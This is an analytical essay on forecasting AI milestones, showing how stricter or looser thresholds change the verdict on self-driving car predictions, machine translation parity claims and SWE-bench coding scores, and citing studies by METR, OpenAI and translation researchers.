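The question of when Level 5 will be reached remains open. The median forecast was June 2030 when 193 people had made forecasts, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after July 2037. The median was August 2029 once 216 people had made forecasts.

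The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood have bet on a similar milestone. Carmack, best known for the video game Doom, says Level 5 cars will be commercially available for passenger use in major cities by 1 January 2030. Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, says they won't be. The loser will give $10,000, possibly adjusted for inflation, to a charity the winner chooses.

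Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* sets out terms that are much more precise than the word "self-driving". The car must perform all driving tasks under all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies, and a passenger only has to get in and choose a destination. "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous in the United States. Waymo already operates in some of these, including Los Angeles and Phoenix, but its cars don't qualify because it restricts where and when they drive.

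Carmack and Atwood could still disagree in 2030 about a car that came close:

- *Cities:* "Any of" the ten cities could mean that one is enough or that all ten are necessary. A car that can drive only in one city is Level 4, so the most sensible reading is that the car must be able to drive everywhere but customers need access to it in only one of the cities.
- *Emergencies:* If floods stop a car, as they stopped Waymo's in Georgia and Texas, Carmack could call them a natural disaster, and Atwood could reply that people drive safely around flooded streets all the time.
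- *Remote help:* The terms require "zero human attention or interaction" during the journey. If this applies only to the passenger, a car could consult a remote assistant and still qualify. If it applies to everyone, one question to an assistant might disqualify it.

Manifold's *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?* excludes availability in select cities. A car must be able to travel from any parking spot in any US city to any parking spot in another, through construction work and in any weather a person could drive in. If a company sold a true Level 5 car only in Los Angeles, Carmack could win his bet while the Manifold question remained unresolved.

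### Brooks and the people helping the cars

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every January since. He predicted that most of the driving milestones would not happen before a given year. A strict threshold makes predictions of this kind more likely to be judged correct, and a loose one does the same for optimistic predictions.

Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off locations before 2032, even within a restricted area. In his January 2025 review he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he did not count the milestone as reached, because there were "humans in the loop" and Waymo was less flexible than human drivers about where it picked people up. He kept both comments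 in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

#### The case for refusing

Brooks objected to remote humans before Waymo succeeded. In January 2019, 21 months before Waymo's public opening, he wrote that truly driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", a comment reproduced in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022). He was discussing a less ambitious taxi milestone, but the comment clearly applies to both.

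Brooks also argues that paying people to help driverless taxis reduces the saving from not paying drivers, which was supposed to make the taxis cheap. He believes Waymo's cars need help every few miles, which would make them a different product from cars that never need help, even if passengers can't tell the difference.

Brooks describes an incident outside his house in November 2025. A lorry was unloading a nine-foot load on his steep street, and an empty Waymo car tried to squeeze past. He thought the car hadn't detected the delivery driver, so he walked towards it until it backed away. It tried twice more before it turned round and left, and Brooks infers that a remote assistant had directed it. He can't confirm this, but if he is right, the car needed a person to solve a problem that a human driver would have understood at once.

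#### The case against refusing

The prediction Brooks published in 2018 did not mention remote help. His note beside it compared the service to what "Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today", which suggests a test based on what passengers can do. By that test, remote staff matter only if they make the service worse.

The 2019 comment is also less decisive than it looks, because driving a car remotely is different from responding to its requests for help. The creator of the Manifold question about Tesla ruled out remote driving but accepted Waymo as the standard for Level 4. He quoted a California filing in which Waymo says the car can proceed on its own after most requests for help. But Waymo also says in the filing that staff can move a car remotely in very limited circumstances, for example from a freeway lane onto the shoulder, at very low speed and over a very short distance.

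More seriously, Brooks has not specified how rarely a car must ask for help before he would call it driverless. He estimates that requests come every few miles, far more often than the one stop per 200 miles in Waymo's California filings, though those may omit brief requests. If Waymo reduced the rate to once in 10,000 miles, we still could not tell from his 2018 wording whether it had reached the milestone. A reader in the forum thread *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) similarly argued that the standard was so ambiguous that nothing Waymo did would meet it.

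Even an explicit rule may not settle whether a milestone has been reached. Manifold's *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* required rides to be completely autonomous "with no human available as a backup". One trader pointed out that Waymo would fail this test. Another replied that everyone assumed the question meant a service like Waymo's.

#### Where the cars stop

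Brooks's second reason is stronger because it comes directly from his prediction. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complained that the company chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him at his house. Waymo has not reached the milestone if "arbitrary" means exactly where the passenger asks, whether or not anyone helps its cars. But if a short walk is acceptable, as it probably is to most passengers, Waymo reached the milestone by the end of 2024 and Brooks's date was wrong.

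Some of his other predictions don't depend on what he decides about remote assistants. He wrote in 2018 that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo had added two cities in 2025, for a total of five, and has since expanded to about 15 markets. It would need to more than triple that number in 2027 to prove him wrong, so he will probably be right.

### The executives' predictions

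Brooks also keeps a list of predictions by industry leaders, which he copied from a website in 2017. In his 2022 review he counted 23 predictions, of which 17 had fallen due. In January 2026 he counted 20, with 18 due. Both times he found that none had come true.

Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, which is still online, gives fuller versions of the predictions. Some are much more accurate under looser thresholds than Brooks's count suggests.

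In October 2017, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that it would take "no more than four years to have fully autonomous cars on the road". He reportedly meant actual cars on the road, with the key legal issues resolved. Three years later, Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix's suburbs, with the state's permission. If a limited unsupervised service is enough, Huang's forecast came true a year early. He was wrong only if the cars had to be much more widely available or work without remote assistance, and his statement included neither condition.

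Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that the company would have driverless cars on the market by 2018. If this meant selling cars to the public, he was wrong, since Google and Waymo have never done so. If it meant selling rides, the answer depends on who was in the car:

- *Supervised use:* Brin was right, because Waymo's commercial service began in December 2018.
- *Driverless rides for invited passengers:* He was right by GJ Open's rules, which Waymo satisfied that March.
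- *Driverless rides for the public:* He was wrong by nearly two years.

Some predictions fail even under a looser threshold. Brooks singles out Audi, whose head of product communications said in 2014 that the next A8 saloon would be able to drive itself "with full autonomy" in 2017. In January 2018, GJ Open asked whether Audi would sell or lease any vehicle with Traffic Jam Pilot, a feature meant to let the car drive itself in slow motorway traffic. Kapoor and colleagues report that Audi had not done so by the July deadline. The company therefore missed a much lower standard than full autonomy, even with several extra months.

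Brooks is right that the industry as a whole expected driverless cars far too soon. But his count of zero depends partly on a strict reading of what the executives promised, and at least Huang's prediction deserves a "yes" on a reasonable reading.

### Seven forecasts under five thresholds

The table shows whether each forecast was correct at its deadline, or as of December 2026 if the deadline is later. It divides limited unsupervised service by whether Waymo chose the passengers, and service counts even if it uses remote advice or requires a short walk to the car. The table omits the benchmark threshold because vehicles in DARPA's Urban Challenge had met it by 2007, before any of these forecasts. Brooks predicted that something would not happen, so his forecast is correct where the threshold was not met.

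| Forecaster | Forecast | Selected demonstration | Supervised use | Driverless rides for invited passengers | Driverless rides for the public | General reliable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin | Driverless cars on the market by 2018 | True | True | True | False | False |
| zavaindar's question | Fully autonomous cars by the start of 2018 | True | True | False | False | False |
| Metaculus question | Self-driving ride service by the end of 2018 | True | True | True | False | False |
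| Good Judgment Open question | Waymo launches a driverless service before July 2018 | True | True | True | False | False |
| Jensen Huang | Fully autonomous cars on the road by October 2021 | True | True | True | True | False |
| John Carmack | Completely autonomous cars in major cities by 2030 | True | True | True | True | Open |
| Brooks | No driverless taxi with arbitrary pick-up before 2032 | False | False | False | False | Open |

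## Machine translation, widely used before it matched professionals

Hundreds of millions of people were using machine translation before it could match a professional, because a bad translation often causes only a moment's confusion. One bad mistake by a driverless car can kill someone, so the cars had to be fairly reliable before the public could ride in them without supervision.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

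On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences in Roman letters, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day.

The system had a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, and six rules, which *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains. For example, the Russian stem "ugl-" could mean either "coal" or "angle". A code in its dictionary entry made the program check the ending that followed, and it printed "angle" for "ugla" and "coal" for "uglya". Other rules swapped two neighbouring words or left one out. The program never looked beyond adjacent items, and no entry had more than two English equivalents.

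The demonstration included more than 60 sentences. Most were about organic chemistry, and many repeated one pattern with different nouns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "They prepare ammonite out of saltpeter". The team chose sentences that avoided most of the difficulties of Russian. There were no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person.

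Hutchins thinks the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same kinds if the team had added words to its dictionary. But the team had written codes specifically for the more varied sentences on politics, law and military affairs, and those codes would not have worked on new sentences. Journalists preferred to quote the varied sentences, so newspaper readers saw the examples that gave the least evidence of what the system could do with unfamiliar text.

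Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side of the project, forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in "important functional areas of several languages". According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Dostert also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. He still badly underestimated the remaining work. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as 100 rules.

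Georgetown received a government grant for a full-scale project in 1956. Its researchers studied the 1954 codes for a few months, then abandoned that approach. They tried to produce useful translations in 1962, three years after the later of Dostert's predicted dates, and still needed people to edit the output.

### What ALPAC measured

By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research. It asked a committee of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to review the results. ALPAC (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing, and concluded that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text. The US Air Force was already using machine drafts that people corrected, so the committee would have had to reach a different conclusion if its definition had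 allowed human editing.

ALPAC cited a study in which people read the same Russian documents in three versions: human translation, raw machine output, and machine output corrected by an editor. The table shows how much worse readers did with the machine versions than with the human translations.

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
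| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The committee also paid for its own experiment. In ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, 36 people, half of whom could read scientific Russian, rated sentences from three human and three machine translations of a Russian book. Those who couldn't read scientific Russian gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 out of 9 for intelligibility, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Some machine-translated sentences still scored higher than some human ones.

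Editing made machine translation too expensive. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for contract translators. Another government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for translations that experts judged better. There was also no shortage of translators, since that service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

ALPAC printed some of the 1954 sentences beside output from four newer systems and observed that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins considers the comparison invalid, because the Georgetown team had built its program around a small set of sentences, while the newer systems were translating an ordinary article on space biology. The committee was partly aware of the problem, since it called the early results "deceptively encouraging". The newer output was less readable because researchers had started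 testing machine translation on text they hadn't chosen to suit the program, not because the technology had become worse in ten years.

According to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and left many people believing it was hopeless.

### Readers who only wanted the gist

ALPAC compared machines with the translators government agencies could already hire. That comparison made sense for the agencies, but it left out readers who would otherwise have had no translation.

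From 1963, a version of the Georgetown system supplied unedited machine translations to scientists at Ispra in Italy, a research centre of the European atomic energy agency. In ALPAC's sample of its output, many Russian words are left untranslated and guinea pigs appear as "maritime piglets". But most of the users Bożena Henisz-Dostert surveyed in the early 1970s were satisfied. They knew their subjects well enough to guess what a strange phrase meant, and could order a proper translation if a paper turned out to be important.

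The web created a much larger group of such readers. In December 1997 the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish, a free service that translated web pages and short texts. Google Translate followed in 2006. In April 2012 Franz Och, who led the research behind it, reported that more than 200 million people used it each month. By 2016 Google reported that it had more than 500 million users and translated over 100 billion words a day.

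The quality was still well below that of a professional. Later in 2016, Google researchers reported that a new system based on neural networks made 60% fewer errors than the one it was replacing, in a test on simple, isolated sentences. Half a billion people had been using the older system, and even the new one was far from perfect.

Simple arithmetic shows why they used it. Suppose a translation is good enough with probability $p$. A good one is worth $v$ to the reader, and a misleading one costs $c$. If the service is free and the alternative is no translation, using it is worthwhile on average when

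$$pv > (1-p)c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{v+c}$$

The same translation system can be very useful to a tourist and too dangerous for a patient. For a tourist reading a menu, the harm from a mistake might be a quarter of the benefit of a good translation, so the system is worth using if it is right at least 20% of the time. For a patient reading instructions for a dangerous drug, the harm might be 99 times the benefit, and the system would have to be right at least 99% of the time.

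Deployment is a stricter threshold than a benchmark only if users need at least the quality that the benchmark requires. Hundreds of millions of people were using machine translation by 2015, although it did not yet match professional translators. Whether a forecast made in 2000 for 2015 proved correct would therefore have depended on which of these milestones it predicted.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

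In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional translators at translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) evaluated the system on the news test set from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition for translation systems. The system combined the output of nine neural networks and picked the most promising translation of each sentence.

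They compared it with other systems and with several human translations, as follows:

1. They commissioned a new human translation of the test set and told the translators not to use online translation services.
2. They hired bilingual crowd workers, 15 for each round of ratings, and showed them a Chinese sentence with one English translation. The workers rated how accurately it conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100.
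3. They mixed in deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to notice them.
4. They converted each worker's ratings into standard deviations above or below that worker's average, so that harsh and generous raters counted equally.

The table gives the combined results of three rounds on the same set of sentences.

| Translation | Average rating | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
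| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| New human translation | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Google's output, corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Sogou, the best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| WMT's original human translation | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Microsoft's online service | 56.0 | −0.398 |
| Google's online service | 54.1 | −0.468 |

The result depends on which human translation is used for comparison. Microsoft's system tied with the new human translation but clearly beat the original one, which contained known errors. If the researchers had used only the original, they could have announced that their system was better than people.

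The claim also applied only to a research system. The online services people were using in October 2017 scored lowest, far below the new human translation. These scores are the clearest evidence that wide use came before professional quality.

#### What "parity" meant

Hassan and colleagues said a system reached human parity if there was "no statistically significant difference" between its scores and those of the human translation. They added that this didn't mean the translations were free of errors, or that the result would apply to other languages or kinds of text. When they checked 500 of their system's translations, they found incorrect words in 7.6% and missing words in 5.5%.

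The weakness of this definition is that a test can fail to find a difference because it is too small or too noisy. A poor system could reach parity if the researchers collected only a few ratings. To show that two translations are about equally good, researchers should choose in advance the largest difference $\delta$ that they would consider unimportant. They should then show that the whole confidence interval for the true difference $d$ lies within that margin:

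$$-\delta < d_{\text{low}} \quad\text{and}\quad d_{\text{high}} < \delta$$

Microsoft's researchers collected many ratings and repeated the test on three other sets of sentences. The human translation scored higher than all of Microsoft's systems on each of these, but the researchers did not count the differences as significant. On one set, it led the best Microsoft system by 0.10 standard deviations, with about 610 ratings of each. A rough calculation suggests that a lead would have to reach about 0.11 to be significant ($1.96\sqrt{2/610}$), if the ratings were independent. The results are compatible with either equal quality or a small human advantage.

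### Whole documents and original Chinese

Two groups of researchers retested the claim within months, using translations that Microsoft had released.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that raters were missing errors because they saw one sentence at a time. They showed human and machine translations side by side to eight professional translators averaging almost 14 years' experience. Four also saw the Chinese text and chose the translation that conveyed its meaning better, while the other four saw only the English and chose the better English. All eight judged both single sentences and whole news articles. Läubli and colleagues excluded some of the sentence ratings because the raters had already seen the articles the sentences came from.

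| Question and unit | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| English, single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| English, whole articles | 50% | 22% | 29% |

The machine's lead in the first row was not statistically significant, which agrees with Microsoft's result. In the other three rows, the translators significantly preferred the human version.

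Professionals judged the translations in both of the first two rows, so the difference comes from whether they saw the whole article. One article was about an app for asking people to move their parked cars. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but Microsoft's system gave it three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". Each name might seem acceptable in a single sentence, but together they would confuse a reader. The system translated every sentence separately, so it couldn't keep the names consistent.

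This was a small study, and the translators often disagreed with each other. When judging whole articles for meaning, they still preferred the machine's version 37% of the time. The study shows that Microsoft's system had not matched the human translators but was close.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found a problem with the test set. About half of its 2,001 sentences came from articles written in Chinese. WMT's translators had translated the rest into Chinese from English articles, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text is easier for a machine to translate because it tends to be simpler and more literal than original writing, and often follows the structure of the language it came from.

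Toral and colleagues asked people to rank the human and machine translations, and analysed the two halves of the test set separately. On text originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the system had not reached parity. They also found that professional translators agreed with each other more often than non-experts did, and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations. The original test's source texts and choice of raters had therefore also made parity easier to reach.

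Members of both groups later co-wrote *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which recommends that professional translators judge whole documents, that the source texts be originals, and that raters consider the quality of the English as well as its accuracy. A forecaster could use these recommendations almost unchanged in a question about translation.

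### Results since 2018

Translation systems have improved so much since 2018 that these studies are now mainly useful as lessons in testing. At WMT 2019, some systems appeared to equal or beat human translators in three language directions. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) retested these claims with professional raters and more context, and found support only for parity in translating English news into German. 2019 is therefore a better date than 2018 for matching professionals on a benchmark, though only for English-to-German news.

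Large language models have since replaced specialised systems at the top of the rankings. The organisers subtitled their 2024 findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". In some language pairs, professional raters now score the best systems as high as the human translations or higher.

The organisers of WMT 2025 responded by making the test harder, using whole documents of several paragraphs and choosing texts that were difficult to translate. The competition covered 30 language pairs, and people rated the translations for about half of them. The Chinese company Tencent announced that its model had come first in 30 of 31 language pairs, although the organisers count only 30 in total. But that ranking came from automatic scoring, which the organisers used only to decide which systems people should rate. A forecaster who accepts "first place at WMT" as evidence therefore needs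 to specify whether this means the automatic or the human ranking.

Novels are harder to translate than news because readers care about style as well as meaning. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025) compared published human translations with the output of nine systems in four language pairs. The human translations were consistently better, and those from even the newest models tended to be more literal and less varied.

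Their results also depended heavily on the rating method. Under the standard method, raters mark and classify individual errors, so a translation that is dull to read can still score well if it contains few errors. By this method, nearly 60% of the human translations appeared no better than the machine ones. When raters instead chose the best and worst versions of a passage, they identified the human translation as better 80–100% of the time.

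Not every study of literary translation has found human work better. TransAgents is a system in which several language models act as translator, editor and proofreader. In a 2024 study by its developers, readers preferred its translations of Chinese web novels to human ones. These readers saw only the English, so they could judge how well it read but not whether it was faithful to the Chinese. Both studies also predate the strongest models of 2026, which may have narrowed the gap.

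Quality also varies between languages, because models learn from existing text and most languages have little. In 2023, Robinson and colleagues found that ChatGPT did worse than a specialised translation system in 84% of about 200 languages, but was competitive in some widely used ones. Newer models translate more languages well, but a high score for German is still weak evidence that a model can translate Haitian Creole.

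### Where mistakes are costly

In a 2019 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate by translating 100 sets of emergency department discharge instructions, 647 sentences in all, into Spanish and Chinese.

| Language | Accurate sentences | Sentences that could cause significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92% | 2% |
| Chinese | 81% | 8% |

A patient has to follow the whole set of instructions, which averaged about 6.5 sentences. If the harmful errors were spread at random, about 12% of the Spanish sets (1 − 0.98^6.5) and 42% of the Chinese sets (1 − 0.92^6.5) would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in the more complicated instructions, so the true shares are likely lower. Even so, a service that translates 92% of sentences accurately can be unsafe to use without a check.

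These results are old, and the systems have improved. Human translators also make mistakes, so the fairest comparison counts their errors too. In a 2024 study in *Pediatrics*, Brewster and colleagues compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on discharge instructions for children. Both systems were about as good as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, raters found potentially harmful errors in about a third of ChatGPT's translations and a quarter of Google's, compared with 8% of the professional ones.

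A US federal rule on discrimination in health care, which took effect in July 2024, requires human review in such cases. Hospitals, insurers and other organisations that receive federal health funding may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if any of these conditions applies:

- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
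- The source contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

The rule sets the threshold by how serious a mistake would be, not by the system's average quality. It allows machine translation of a hospital's discharge instructions only under supervision, however well the model does at WMT.

In 2018 a federal judge in Kansas excluded drugs found in a car because a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask for permission to search it. The Spanish it produced literally meant "Can I find the car?", so the driver's agreement was poor evidence that he had consented to a search. The translation might have been good enough for asking directions, but not for asking a driver to give up a constitutional right.

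### The translation tasks in the 2016 survey

In the 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated when various tasks, including three translation tasks, would become feasible. The dates below are when the typical respondent thought each translation task would have an even chance of being feasible.

| Task | Even chance after |
|---|---|
| Translate most kinds of text in most popular languages about as well as a fluent bilingual person with no skill in translation | 8 years |
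| Translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films | 10 years |
| Translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using one document that exists in both languages | 17 years |

Levermore counted none of the three as met in February 2023. The first is the most debatable. It compares the system with a non-professional, which is a much lower standard than Microsoft's claim of parity. Hassan and colleagues reported in 2018 that their system was significantly better than non-professional translators. But they also complained that many crowd workers had only a rudimentary grasp of one of the languages, so those translators may not have been fluent in both. Their result also covered only news articles in one language pair, while the survey's task covers most kinds of text and most popular languages.

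Someone scoring the first task today would probably mark it as met, given how well language models translate widely used languages. The researchers' forecast of an even chance by 2024 therefore looks about right. If Levermore had counted the task as met in 2023, the experts' Brier score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.24.

The closest attempt at the third task involves Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues created a test in which a model translates Kalamang using a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. This doesn't meet the survey's description, which allows only one bilingual document and requires the system to match a team of experts. But it is good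 evidence that the task may become feasible before 2033, the year by which the researchers gave it an even chance.

### When AI could translate

The table treats a benchmark result as matching professional translators. A lower pass mark would give an earlier date.

| Threshold | Event | Date or status | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected demonstration | Georgetown and IBM translate more than 60 Russian sentences | January 1954 | Chose the sentences and wrote the dictionary codes to suit them |
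| Supervised use | The US Air Force has editors correct machine translations of Russian documents | By 1964 | Corrected the output |
| Limited unsupervised service: scientists | Researchers at Ispra receive unedited translations | 1963 | Worked out unclear passages from their knowledge of the subject |
| Limited unsupervised service: the public | AltaVista opens Babel Fish | December 1997 | Decided whether the gist was good enough |
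| Benchmark result: single sentences | Microsoft claims parity on Chinese-English news | March 2018; failed on whole articles | Rated sentences without seeing the rest of the article |
| Benchmark result: stricter retest | Parity on English-German news survives a second evaluation | 2019 system, retested in 2020 | Wrote the translations used for comparison and judged the results |
| General reliable use | None | Not shown by the evaluations of 2024 and 2025 | Review medical translations and translate most published novels |

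## Coding, from passing tests to accepted changes

A computer can check a program by running it, whereas judging a translation takes a skilled reader. This makes coding benchmarks easy to mark, and people often cite the scores as evidence that AI can write software. But the maintainers who decide which changes a software project accepts want more than code that passes its tests.

### How SWE-bench marks an answer

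Academic researchers released SWE-bench in October 2023, with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes from an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. A programmer had already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers reviewed and merged into the project's main version. The benchmark works as follows:

1. The evaluators restore the project's code to its state just before the fix.
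2. They give the model this code and the text of the issue.
3. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch.
4. A program applies the patch and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of them failed before the original fix and passed after it. Others passed all along, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything.
5. The model gets credit only if every one of these tests passes.

Nobody reads the patch, and a model gets no credit for a partial fix.

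In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that programmers had checked for fairness. Leading models solved about half of these by early 2025, and Anthropic reported scores of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The rise from 2% to 94% exaggerates the models' improvement, because the later problems had been screened and because Claude 2 had to write its patch in one attempt, whereas later systems could explore the code and run it. But most of the rise is real, since scores on the same 500 problems nearly doubled between early 2025 and April 2026.

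### Passing changes that maintainers would reject

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of the tasks, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed its work by hand, and none of the changes they reviewed were ready to merge. To be ready, a change had to work, come with adequate tests and documentation, follow the project's formatting rules and be readable enough to maintain.

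This was a small study of one model, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. The tasks were also large, since the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a better test, which is review by the projects' own maintainers. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted the change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason.

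Maintainers can also be strict or inconsistent when they review people's code, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The models passed the automatic tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower, or about 24 points lower after adjustment. METR concluded that, even with the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed.

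The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups:

- *Code quality:* The change was verbose, for example, or didn't follow the project's standards.
- *Damage elsewhere:* It solved the issue but broke other code.
- *Core functionality:* It didn't properly solve the issue, although it had passed the tests.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious because they came from poor code quality instead of failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

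METR also tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still only about half as high as under the automatic tests, so strictness about style can't explain the whole gap.

The study may still underestimate what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a change after the maintainers comment on it. METR thinks that better instructions might fix many of the quality problems, and the newest model in the study dates from September 2025. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the models, and they may have recognised some of the human changes.

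The date of a coding milestone can depend on whether changes are judged by tests or by maintainers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, passed the tests on 51 of the 95 issues. If passing the tests is enough, a forecast that AI would soon resolve half of these issues had come true by then. Before the adjustment, however, maintainers accepted only about a third to a half as many changes as passed the tests. At that rate, even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed on 63 issues, would have had at most about a third of its attempts accepted as submitted.

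METR also found some evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores. The evidence is weak because the difference mostly disappears when only models that were the best available at their release are compared.

### Correct changes that fail the tests

Automatic marking can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any flaws they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

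Most of the flaws were of two kinds:

- *Tests that are too narrow:* In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a model can fix the problem with a differently named function and still fail.
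- *Tests that are too wide:* In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate issues. The benchmark described only one of them but tested all three, and OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly and failed on the other two.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A programmer who solved every problem except these would score about 84%.

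Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% is well above that. It failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed the tests on at least 50 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, or learned them in training, since OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems before. Either way, the last ten points or so are poor evidence of skill at fixing unfamiliar bugs.

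SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to improve on SWE-bench Verified, has similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reported that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Programmers write issues and pull requests for each other, often over a long discussion, and write tests to check one specific change. A model that receives only the issue may lack information that everyone in the original discussion had.

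#### Whether the two errors cancel out

For the models METR studied, the tests rejected too few acceptable changes to offset the unacceptable ones they passed. About 44% of the models' attempts failed the tests, and more than half of those would have had to be good enough to merge to close the gap of 24 percentage points. When METR had maintainers check 31 failed changes covering 27 issues, they found an acceptable change for only one issue.

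That result seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because the two measured different things. OpenAI looked for problems whose tests could fail a correct answer, while METR looked for correct answers among changes that had failed. When a weak model's patch fails a badly designed test, the patch may have been wrong anyway. METR's sample is also so small that it could have missed a moderate error rate.

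Once a model has improved enough to fail only 6% of the problems, many of the remaining failures may be the benchmark's fault. Maintainers might still reject a large share of the model's changes that pass the tests, and a higher test score would not reveal this. Because a benchmark can be both too hard and too easy, a forecaster can't correct for its flaws by adding or subtracting a few points.

### A port of half a million lines

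Bun, a popular toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, is a much larger example than anything in SWE-bench. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer. Bun had crashes and memory leaks, and he wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them.

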